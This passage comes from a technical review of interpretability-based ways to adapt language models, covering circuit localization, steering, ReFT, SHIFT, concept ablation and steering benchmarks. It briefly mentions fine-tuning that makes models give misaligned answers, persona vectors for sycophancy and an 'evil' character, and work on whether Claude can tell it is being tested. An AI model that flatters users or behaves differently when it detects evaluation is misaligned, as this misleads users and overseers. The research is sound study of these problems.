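loss = −(logit of "the" − logit of "no") + λ × (sum of the mask values)

A mask value of 1 doubles a component's output. Earlier uses of mask learning blended activations from two prompts to find out what a component currently contributes. This version finds components that would help if they were stronger, which is closer to what an engineer wants to know before training.

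In the third stage, the researchers trained the chosen components for up to 50 steps, using the logit difference as the loss, and kept the version that did best on separate validation problems. The table shows accuracy on the test problems. For LoRA, they used a larger set of ordinary examples instead of pivotal tokens.

| Model | Before | Chosen components | All components | LoRA | Share of components chosen |
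|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% | 1.59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 0.17% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% | 0.25% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% | 0.44% |

The largest gain from training only the chosen components was 11.4 percentage points, in Gemma-2-2B. According to the paper's abstract, the method changes "as little as 1.59%" of components, but that is the largest share in the paper's results, and the smallest is 0.13%. These shares count a neuron and a part of an attention head equally, although the head has far more weights. In Gemma-2-2B, the mask included about 180 of the model's 208 query heads.

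The fourth column matters most for judging the explanation. When the researchers skipped the second stage and trained every component on the same pivotal tokens, accuracy was at most 1.2 points above or below that of the masked version, which is about how much results varied between random seeds. The choice of token clearly mattered. When they used the first token that differed instead of the pivotal one, the masked version of Gemma-2-2B gained only 2.9 points. An engineer could therefore get nearly all of the improvement by finding where the reasoning fails and training the whole model there.

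The researchers also tested whether the mask protects other abilities, using MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA to measure general knowledge and truthfulness. After training on pivotal tokens, no score fell by more than 0.6 points, with or without the mask. The mask did help with the cruder choice of token in Gemma-2-9B, where TriviaQA fell by 4.0 points without it and 0.4 with it. LoRA's largest drop was 2.0 points, on TruthfulQA in Gemma-2-2B.

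LoRA beat the method in two of the four models, but it was sensitive to the learning rate. On Gemma-2-9B, one rate gave 85.0% and the next higher rate gave 66.8%. The researchers didn't run a control that applied the same training to an equal number of randomly chosen components, so it's unclear whether these particular components mattered or whether almost any small set would have worked.

### How far circuits move during fine-tuning

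Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran that control in *Navigating by Old Maps* and also measured how circuits change during training. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B for ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), with 20 measurements in each. Their 15 datasets included arithmetic, sentiment, pronouns and factual questions. A component in this study is a single weight matrix in an attention head or an MLP layer.

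Their first measure, circuit distance, compares the causal effect of every connection before and after training:

circuit distance = sum over connections of |effect before − effect after|

They then scale the result so that tasks with larger logits don't automatically have larger distances. If three connections have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before training and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 afterwards, the distance before scaling is 1.0. The total effect hasn't changed, but the first and third connections have swapped effects.

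The second measure, circuit stability, is the average rank correlation between circuits found on two random samples, each containing a fifth of the data. It is 1 if the connections have the same order of importance in both samples. A large distance with high stability means that the mechanism has settled in other components. If both distance and stability are low, the model is using the same components but still changing what they do.

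When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B, attention circuits usually moved further than MLP circuits:

| Task | Attention distance (× 10⁻⁵) | MLP distance (× 10⁻⁵) | Attention stability | MLP stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Facts from FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
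| Facts from zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Chen and colleagues call the first two tasks skills and the last two knowledge. Skills depend more on attention, so the researchers expect a circuit found before training to become outdated sooner for a skill than for a fact. They suggest that MLP circuits change less because MLP layers have many more parameters, which makes the stored information harder to change.

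Circuits changed even when the model was trained on examples it already answered correctly. The researchers picked 500 such examples from each of three tasks, and training on them lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points. On the pronoun task, the MLP circuit moved slightly further than the attention circuit, an exception to the pattern. Increasing the indirect-object dataset from 500 to 100,000 examples reduced the attention distance only from 1.57 to 1.50, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the movement. Adding retained tasks had a larger effect. With induction as the target, going from none to ten raised the attention distance from 1.43 to 1.85.

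### The random-selection control

To test locate-then-update, Chen and colleagues identified the 800 most important components in Mistral-7B before training, about a fifth of the total, and trained only those. They compared this with training the whole model and with training 800 random components. The random set had the same mix of attention and MLP components as the circuit, so the control also used a little information from the circuit analysis.

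On arithmetic, training only the localized components beat full fine-tuning on both the target task and the retained task, OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. But it had no substantial advantage over training random components. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from restricting training, not from using the circuit to choose which components to train. They think having fewer weights to adjust may make the problem easier.

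They then had the model unlearn either induction or the biology knowledge in WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Forget efficacy is 1 minus accuracy on the task the model should forget, so higher is better.

| Task to forget | Components trained | Forget efficacy | Accuracy on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 46.7% |
| Biology | 800 random | 0.716 | 44.1% |
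| Biology | 800 localized | 0.736 | 45.7% |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 32.4% |
| Induction | 800 random | 0.952 | 35.9% |
| Induction | 800 localized | 0.955 | 36.7% |

Localization beat random choice by 2.0 points for biology and 0.3 for induction. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to MLP circuits moving more slowly. They believe this is why localization has looked successful in earlier work on unlearning and fact editing, which mostly involves knowledge tasks.

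A gap of 2 points is weak evidence for such a general explanation. WMDP-Bio questions have four options, so guessing would give a forget efficacy of 0.75, which leaves a good method little room to beat an adequate one. The explanation fits Guo and colleagues' experiment with athletes much better, where training the fact-lookup layers almost entirely stopped the model from giving the old answer, while training random components hardly did.

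Chen and colleagues also tried circuits of 500 to 4,000 components on arithmetic. They report that training the localized components beat training randomly chosen ones when the circuit had around 3,000 to 3,500 components, and argue that a circuit of this size includes components that become important only during training. But such a circuit also includes nearly 80% of the model's components, so training it is close to full fine-tuning. The advantage was also small, since at every size both methods scored between 71% and 76% on arithmetic and between 24% and 27% on OpenBookQA.

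These figures also make it harder to explain why restricted training beat full fine-tuning. If the reason were that fewer weights were adjusted, accuracy should have fallen as the researchers trained more components, but it hardly changed. Full fine-tuning also changes weights that the researchers didn't count as components, such as the token embeddings. Freezing those weights may be part of the benefit, but they didn't test this separately.

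The method used to find the circuit may also matter. The main experiments used edge pruning. On the pronoun task, training the components chosen by attribution patching gave 91% accuracy, compared with 84% for edge pruning and 88% for ACDC. Chen and colleagues suggest that attribution patching has an advantage because it uses gradients, which also determine how training changes the weights. On arithmetic, however, the three methods were within 3 points of each other.

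### Finding the circuit after training

If circuits are poor guides to what to train because they change during training, a circuit found at the end of training should work better. Chen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning all of Mistral-7B on arithmetic and finding the circuit in the fine-tuned model. They then returned to the original model and trained only the components in that circuit. This improved accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA over their earlier approach.

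The result supports their explanation, but an engineer would have to complete the fine-tuning before she could find out what to fine-tune. *Beyond Static Interpretability*, an August 2026 paper by some of the same researchers, tries to predict the later circuit instead. The method needs more than the original weights. It first runs a short trial on 1% of the training data, at 1% of the usual learning rate, to see which way the weights move. It then estimates each component's effect after full training:

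predicted effect = current effect + ½ × [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] × KΔθ

θ stands for the original weights, and Δθ is the change from the trial. S measures how fast a component's effect changes as the weights change, and K is how many times further the full training will go than the trial. Since nobody knows the right K in advance, the researchers average over ten values.

In the two-weight model, the second component starts with no effect on x₁ + x₂. One training step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises w₂ from 0 to 0.04. If K is 25, the method predicts a final value of 1, which solves the task and makes the second component look as important as the first.

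The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B in two ways. In one, they trained only the highest-scoring 20% of individual weights. In the other, they used LoRA and gave every component a correction matrix, with larger matrices for components with higher scores. Their random control used the same distribution of matrix sizes but assigned the sizes to components at random. The table shows accuracy on the target task.

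| How they chose what to train | Logic, individual weights | Arithmetic, individual weights | Logic, LoRA | Arithmetic, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 69.3% | 15.7% | 99.7% | 71.8% |
| Random | 88.3% | 43.8% | 99.6% | 76.4% |
| Original model | 87.5% | 55.8% | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| Model after the trial | 92.8% | 87.2% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Prediction | 98.5% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

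The result in the third row conflicts with *Navigating by Old Maps*. On arithmetic, choosing which weights to train by their importance in the original model beat choosing at random by 12 points, or by 7 with LoRA. On logic, it made almost no difference. But the arithmetic tasks differ. The one in the third row is multiple choice, and some of the wrong options are strings of random letters, so the model can rule them out without doing arithmetic.

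Most of the improvement came from the trial. An engineer can get that part without the formula by training briefly on a small sample, running attribution patching on the result, and then training the selected components in the original model. The full prediction added 11.6 points on arithmetic with individual weights but only 0.4 with LoRA. The researchers report that its advantage grew on harder problems, with up to seven digits or six steps.

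The comparison with full fine-tuning is much less convincing. Full fine-tuning scored 15.7%, barely above the roughly 14% expected from guessing among seven options, so it taught the model almost nothing. The researchers used the same learning rate for every method, and a better one might have changed the full fine-tuning result considerably. Much of the improvement may also come from LoRA. The researchers acknowledge that CircuitLoRA, an earlier method that also combines circuits with LoRA, came second in their main comparison, with 98.6% on arithmetic.

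It is also unclear whether the method works because it predicts the final mechanism. On four standard circuit tasks, 28% to 36% of its top 50 components were among the top 50 in the fully fine-tuned model, compared with 18% to 24% for circuits from the original model. Most of the predicted components were therefore wrong. Components chosen after the trial matched no better than the original ones (18% to 22%), yet they were much better for learning arithmetic. The overlap and training results come from different tasks, so they don't settle the question, but a component may be useful to train without being important in the finished model.

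The paper tested the random control only on the target task. It reports better scores on general benchmarks than earlier localization methods, but doesn't show whether random selection would have preserved general abilities equally well. The tasks also have very short answers, usually one token, and the paper lists longer outputs as an unsolved problem.

### Adapting to languages with little data

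The main reason to freeze part of a model is to protect its other abilities. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) examined this more closely than the other studies in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*. They found the attention heads that Llama-3.2-1B already uses to judge sentiment in Indonesian, then trained those heads on sentiment in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau, with 25 to 100 training examples per language.

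Patching was difficult because ordinary reviews and comments don't come in matched pairs that differ in only one respect. The researchers instead calculated each head's average activation over equal numbers of examples with each label. They treated the difference from that average as the head's response to the text, and followed its effect through later layers to the output. A head's score at the output is

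score = (effect on the right label's logit) − (average effect on the other labels' logits)

A head with a large effect in favour of the wrong label therefore gets a low score. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring heads from their selection, which left a circuit of about 63 of the model's 512 heads. They trained these heads and the small normalization layers, which together hold 2.355% of the model's weights.

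The controls trained the same number of heads from outside the circuit. One set had scores close to zero, one had the most negative scores, and one was chosen at random. Because the random set can't include circuit heads by chance, it is a stricter test of whether other heads can learn the task.

Ablating the circuit confirmed that it mattered. Accuracy in Indonesian fell by 53%, compared with 14% when random heads were ablated. In the four target languages, it fell by 17% to 43%, compared with 2% to 21% for random heads. The effect was weakest in Buginese, so a circuit found in one language isn't equally relevant to every other language.

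But training the circuit didn't always give the best accuracy in the new language. Training random heads, heads with negative scores or the full model sometimes did as well. Nur'aini and colleagues call this capacity recruitment, meaning that heads that weren't doing the target task before learn to do it during training. The advantage of training the circuit was that it most consistently preserved sentiment accuracy in Indonesian and performance on a related task, identifying emotions. It also preserved the original language better when the researchers taught models to judge whether one sentence implies another in Thai, Vietnamese, Spanish and Chinese.

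Recruitment is a simple explanation for these results. If training repurposes heads that were doing something else, the model can improve at the target task but get worse at what those heads did before. This is less likely when training on sentiment examples changes only heads that already judge sentiment. An engineer who measured only the target task would see no reason to prefer training the circuit.

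### What could explain the different results

The studies differ in more than whether localization worked:

| Study | What the researchers trained | Random control | Target task, compared with random | Retained tasks, compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | 0.13% to 1.59% of heads and neurons | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| *Navigating by Old Maps* | About 20% of weight matrices | Same number and same mix | Almost equal on skills, 2 points better on biology | Up to 1.6 points better |
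| *Beyond Static Interpretability*, original circuit | 20% of weights, or LoRA on every component | Same sizes, assigned at random | 7 to 12 points better on arithmetic, about equal on logic | Not reported |
| Nur'aini and colleagues | About 12% of heads, plus normalization | Same number of heads from outside the circuit | Sometimes no better | Better |

Circuit size probably explains some of the disagreement. A random fifth of a 7-billion-parameter model contains about a fifth of any circuit and more than a billion weights, which may be enough to learn to continue a repeated sequence. A random 0.17% would contain almost none of the circuit and have much less capacity, so the choice of components might matter more at that size.

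The result also depends on which other abilities the model is meant to keep. Nur'aini and colleagues found that training the circuit helped to preserve abilities closely related to the target, such as the same task in another language. Chen and colleagues tested science questions, which have little to do with arithmetic or induction. An engineer who wants to preserve sentiment analysis in Indonesian may be right to train the sentiment heads, but she can't tell from their location which heads the model uses for science.

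The length of training may also contribute. Prakash and colleagues trained for at most 50 steps on models that could already solve many of the problems, so their circuits had little time to move. Chen and colleagues trained for ten epochs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues' circuits also moved on tasks the model had already mastered.

Chen and colleagues varied circuit size on its own, but even their smallest circuit had 500 components, about an eighth of the model's total. The most useful missing experiment is to repeat Constructive Circuit Amplification with a random mask, because its circuits are much smaller. If training a random 0.17% of Gemma-2-9B's components gained much less than the 7.4 points gained by training the chosen ones, the selection would clearly matter at that size. But training every component on the same pivotal tokens gained 6.8 points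 without a circuit, so an engineer would still have to show that the mask protects something she wants to keep.

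## Can an engineer adapt a model by acting on its internal features?

An engineer can change a model's activations while it runs, instead of training part of the model. She can make the change stronger or weaker, apply it only to some users, or switch it off. But she has to find a direction in activation space that corresponds to the behaviour she wants to change.

### Adding a vector while the model runs

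Steering adds a fixed vector w to the activations h at one layer:

new h = h + α × w

The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. The simplest way to get w is to collect some texts that have a property and some that don't, run the model on both, and subtract the averages:

w = (mean activation on texts with the property) − (mean activation on texts without it)

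Researchers often rescale w to length 1 so that α alone determines the size of the push.

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. The first is high when the text is about baseball, and the second is high when the text responds to the user's request. Two texts about baseball give (5, 4) and (7, 4), and two texts about other subjects give (0, 3) and (0, 5). The averages are (6, 4) and (0, 4), so the difference is (6, 0), and w, the unit vector in that direction, is (1, 0).

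The engineer now steers the model while it answers a request for a cake recipe. The request produces the activation (0, 4). Transformers rescale the residual stream before using it, and in this example the rescaling divides the activation by its length. The model mentions baseball if the first rescaled number is above 0.5, and gives the recipe if the second is above 0.5.

| α | Activation | After rescaling | What the model writes |
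|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | A recipe |
| 1 | (1, 4) | (0.24, 0.97) | A recipe |
| 3 | (3, 4) | (0.60, 0.80) | A recipe that mentions baseball |
| 12 | (12, 4) | (0.95, 0.32) | Something about baseball, with no recipe |

The vector never changes the second number, but a large enough α makes that number too small by comparison to matter. Unlike this vector, real ones also tend to include unintended features. If the baseball texts had been chattier than the others, w would have included some chattiness, and the recipe would have become chattier as α increased.

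The right steering strength can differ between versions of the same model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steered Apertus, an open language model, towards an "evil" character at different stages of its training. A multiplier of 0.5 worked on later versions but made the earliest ones incoherent, so the researchers used 0.2 for those. They also had to choose new multipliers for chat-trained models.

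A vector can change a behaviour without isolating the mechanism behind it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared two ways to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear: a vector made specifically for sycophancy, and general vectors for roles such as a sceptic or a judge. The best role vectors achieved 68% of the targeted vector's effect in a Gemma model and 98% in a Qwen model, although they pointed in quite different directions from it. An engineer whose vector works should therefore try a few unrelated ones before concluding that she has found where the model represents the behaviour. The study didn't test whether the models kept their general abilities.

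### Learning the intervention from examples

Instead of calculating a vector from averages, an engineer can train the intervention itself. *ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning, bases its main method, LoReFT, on the interchange interventions used in distributed alignment search. Their formula, with h from the base input and s from the source input, is

new h = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

The rows of R are a few perpendicular directions of length 1, and Rh gives the activation's coordinates along them. LoReFT has no second input, so it learns what the new coordinates should be:

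new h = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Training adjusts R, W and b on examples of the target task and leaves the model's own weights frozen. For example, if h = (1, 2) and R has the single row (0.6, 0.8), then Rh = 2.2. If Wh + b is 5.2, LoReFT adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8), and the activation becomes (2.8, 4.4). The coordinate along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), stays at 0.4.

Steering is the special case in which W equals R. The two terms cancel, and the formula adds the same vector Rᵀb to every activation. In general, LoReFT can add a different vector for each input, which makes it more flexible than steering with a fixed vector.

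The researchers compared LoReFT with LoRA on models that are now several generations old. The percentages in brackets give the number of parameters each method trained relative to the size of the model.

| Model and test | LoReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, commonsense questions | 80.2% (0.031%) | 74.7% (0.826%) |
| LLaMA-13B, commonsense questions | 83.3% (0.025%) | 80.5% (0.670%) |
| Llama-3 8B, commonsense questions | 86.6% (0.026%) | 80.8% (0.700%) |
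| LLaMA-7B, arithmetic | 42.6% (0.031%) | 46.9% (0.826%) |
| LLaMA-13B, arithmetic | 49.6% (0.025%) | 51.1% (0.670%) |
| Llama-2 7B, following instructions (win rate against an older model) | 85.6% (0.0039%) | 81.5% (0.1245%) |

The LoRA scores come from earlier papers, so LoRA and LoReFT may not have been tuned with equal care. DoRA, a refinement of LoRA, scored 85.2% on the commonsense questions with Llama-3 8B, only slightly below LoReFT.

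LoReFT did worse on arithmetic, where the model has to write out its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, LLaMA-7B scored 26.0% with LoReFT and 37.5% with LoRA. The researchers suspect that the intervention has less effect on long answers because it acts only on tokens in the prompt. LoReFT also adds a little computation to every prompt. LoRA avoids this because an engineer can merge its corrections into the weights. *HEFT* (2025), which builds on this work, lists interference between learned skills as an open problem.

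Orgad and colleagues count representation fine-tuning among the well-validated uses of interpretability. It takes its formula from a method for testing explanations, but an engineer can use it without knowing what any direction in R represents. *ReFT* doesn't establish exactly why the method works. It suggests that the method may create new causal pathways as well as strengthen old ones. The results show that activations are an efficient place to train a model, but not that understanding the model's features helps.

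### Removing gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest case of people reading a model's features and then using what they learned. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every answer right by identifying gender. The goal was then to adapt it to classify biographies of men and women in both professions, without labelled examples of male nurses or female professors.

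Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features, and estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Have a person inspect the influential features and judge which are relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original data with those features still switched off.

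The classifier used Pythia-70M, a small language model. The first step found 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at passages from general text that activated it strongly and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was removed. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women in women's biographies.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

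| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

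With further training, SHIFT did almost as well as a classifier trained on the balanced data that the engineer in this scenario doesn't have. It also beat concept bottleneck probing, which trains a classifier using only how closely each text matches a list of concepts.

The comparison with the other set of 55 features is the best evidence that human judgement helped. Marks and colleagues chose that set from the same 67 by measuring which features mattered most for identifying gender in the balanced data. Its overall accuracy matched that of the human choices, but its accuracy on the worst group was 13 points lower. Reading the features therefore worked at least as well as ranking them by causal effect, even though the ranking used labels that the human judges didn't have.

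The researchers also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret so few of them. In their tests on subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 features explained most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Later work on neuron circuits disputes the size of this gap.

SHIFT meets more of an engineer's requirements than most methods in this field. She learns which features to switch off and roughly what they represent, and she needs no examples from the new setting. But the evidence is a single test with two professions and a model of 70 million parameters. In a large model, a person might have to read thousands of influential features. The autoencoders also miss some of the information in the activations, so part of an unwanted signal could remain after the features are switched off.

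### Changing what a model learns from its data

SHIFT lets a classifier learn the wrong signal and then removes it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, try to stop the model from learning it at all. The engineer finds directions for concepts that she doesn't want the model to rely on, and removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. For a direction w of length 1, the operation is

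new h = h − (w · h) × w

A tiny classifier shows why removing a feature during training changes what a model learns. Its output is u × g + v × p, where g stands for gender, p stands for profession, and both are 1 or −1. In the training data, g always equals p, and the right output is p. If the weights u and v start at zero, training raises them together until each is 0.5. For a new person with g = 1 and p = −1, the output is then 0, which favors neither answer. If the engineer instead sets g to zero during training, u has no effect on the output and stays at zero, while v rises to 1. The classifier then gives the right answer for the new person, −1, even after the engineer restores g.

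In Casademunt and colleagues' main example, fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can have the unintended effect of making it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They report that their method reduced these misaligned answers tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. They also report that it can make a model less sensitive to a misleading cue, even when every training example contains that cue.

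An earlier version of the method, from *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt et al., 2025), had mixed results. It completely removed the misleading cue in a task about gender bias. It succeeded in 10 of 16 versions of a second task, in which the model saw more than one multiple-choice question and had to learn which to answer. Success depends on how cleanly the model represents the unwanted concept, because an engineer has to find a direction for the concept before removing it.

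Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) does almost the opposite. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how an automated procedure finds this vector from a written description of the trait. The procedure generates responses with and without the trait, takes the difference between their average activations, and picks the layer where steering has the strongest effect. According to The Decoder, the models tested included Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

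An engineer can suppress the trait by subtracting this vector from a trained model's activations, but Anthropic found that this could also make the model less capable. In preventive steering, the engineer instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards.

Although the vector increases flattery while it is applied, it can keep fine-tuning from making the model more flattering after the vector is removed. Suppose the level of flattery in the training examples is 4 and the model's own level is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to raise the level by 3. If the engineer's vector already supplies those 3 points, the model can match the examples without that change to its weights. When she removes the vector, the model goes back to 1. Anthropic reports that this method, called preventive steering, limited the unwanted change in character with little or no loss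 of general ability.

Both methods need a direction that represents the unwanted concept and little else. If the direction for flattery also represents ordinary politeness, preventive steering may stop the model from learning to be polite, even if the engineer wanted it to learn that from the same examples.

Features can also provide the training signal. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses them to teach a model to fix its own hallucinations, which are false statements presented as facts. Checking each attempted fix with a large language model is slow and expensive, so the researchers have Gemini 2.5 Pro grade a set of attempts and train probes to predict those grades from a model's activations. The probes then score many more attempts while the model learns by trial and error. Separate probes grade corrections and retractions, because a response can be a good retraction but a poor correction.

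A probe can detect information the model doesn't use. That is its main weakness as an explanation, but it matters less when the probe supplies a reward, because a reward only has to distinguish good attempts from bad ones. However, training may find wrong answers that score well with the probe, so an engineer would need to keep checking some answers with the original grader.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

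Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AxBench* to compare steering with simpler methods. Each test used 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models. Methods that needed training data could use up to 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without it. The researchers then gave the model ordinary instructions, such as a request for advice, and tried to make it work the concept into its answers.

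Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. The table averages their results over two layers of each model.

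| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.17 means more than 80% of the answers failed completely on at least one of the three ratings. Prompting did much better in the larger model, but steering with features didn't. LoReFT beat LoRA again, although the same Stanford group developed both LoReFT and the benchmark. ReFT-r1, which the same paper introduced, learns a single direction for both detecting a concept and steering towards it.

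How well a direction detected a concept poorly predicted how well it steered the model. The researchers measured detection by how often a text with the concept scored higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Probes scored 0.94 on detection, but steering with the same directions scored only 0.10. When the researchers used the training examples to pick the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92 while the steering score fell slightly. An engineer who picks a feature because it is active on the right texts may therefore find that increasing its activation has little effect.

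With every steering method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions, as in the cake example. In the earlier layers, even the concept rating eventually fell. Wu and colleagues conclude that steering still performs far worse than prompting and fine-tuning, but they accept that poor labels explain part of the autoencoders' result. Many labels described particular words rather than broader ideas. The test also suits prompting, because chat training taught Gemma to follow requests like "mention baseball".

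### Better ways to choose features

Several later papers argue that steering with SAE features did poorly in AxBench mostly because the wrong features were chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selects features by an output score, which measures whether turning a feature up promotes the tokens it is supposed to promote. Dropping features with low scores made steering more successful, even in the later layers of two Gemma 2 models. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour aren't always the best for steering. It suggests adding features whose directions are similar to that of a probe for the behaviour.

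The layer matters too. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how strongly researchers had to turn up each feature to get a response. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 needed more than the maximum strength in the experiment, compared with 46% at layer 36.

The most direct reply is Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They labelled features in Gemma-2-9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They labelled a feature "baseball", for example, if it was active mainly on posts with that tag. For each site, they kept up to 50 of the best matches between features and tags and steered with those features on AxBench's test. On several sites, the scores came close to the LoRA score from the original benchmark, but prompting still did better.

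This shows that some features are much better for steering than AxBench's average suggests, but the comparison is biased in their favor. Jørgensen and Hansen tested the features that best matched common topics, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, which are often more awkward. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, so LoRA might have too if they had retrained it. Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing a separate strength for each feature as a difference from AxBench, but AxBench's researchers say they also chose a strength for each concept.

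One of Jørgensen and Hansen's results does support the use of explanations. Removing the output score from the selection process made little difference, so features chosen only by what they respond to usually had the matching effect on the output. This is more encouraging than AxBench's finding about detection, but it applies to features that match their labels unusually closely. Even so, they describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research.

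An engineer who has hundreds of tagged posts for choosing a feature could also use them to train a steering vector or a LoRA directly. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents RePS, a method that trains an intervention both to add a concept and to suppress it. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS outperformed steering methods trained with the usual objective and came much closer to matching the performance of prompting.

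RePS also showed that steering has an advantage when the aim is to keep a concept out of the model's answers. Some users' prompts could override a written instruction not to mention the concept, but the same prompts didn't defeat the trained intervention. Prompting is therefore the better choice for getting a model to mention a subject such as baseball, but an engineer who wants the model to avoid a subject despite hostile users has a reason to act on its activations.

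### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

Results like these have changed some researchers' goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team says that it has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for those problems. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team recommends that they set a time limit and then test their findings on a proxy task.

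The team also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods first and designing more complicated ones only after those fail. The simple methods it lists include prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), team member Neel Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

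Some researchers think this standard is too narrow. A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that people can rarely predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin for a practical plan in advance. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability tools by whether they improve a chosen measure. These objections are good reasons to keep funding basic research, but not for an engineer to use a complicated method when a simple one would change her model just as well.

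An engineer with the biased biographies from the SHIFT experiment could start by deleting names and pronouns and retraining the classifier. Marks and colleagues don't include this among their baselines. Deleting these words would take much less work than reading 67 features, but it would miss less obvious signs of gender, such as the name of a women's college. It would also help only if she already suspected gender was the problem, whereas SHIFT could reveal a signal she hadn't thought to look for.

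## Can training make a model's mechanisms easier to find and change?

Most of the methods described so far start from a trained model. Training rewarded the model for good outputs regardless of how it produced them, so one behaviour may depend on hundreds of components that also contribute to other behaviours. An engineer who controls the training can add a constraint that makes each behaviour depend on fewer components, or can choose in advance which part of the model will learn a particular ability.

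### A network with very few connections

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of their weights at exactly zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. If the limit is two weights, [0.9 −0.2; 0.1 0.7] becomes [0.9 0; 0 0.7]. The optimizer still computes gradients for the zeros, so a zeroed weight can return later if it grows large enough. They started with all the weights and gradually lowered the limit until the sparsest models had about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. Each neuron in such a model reads only a few numbers from the residual stream and writes to only a few, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

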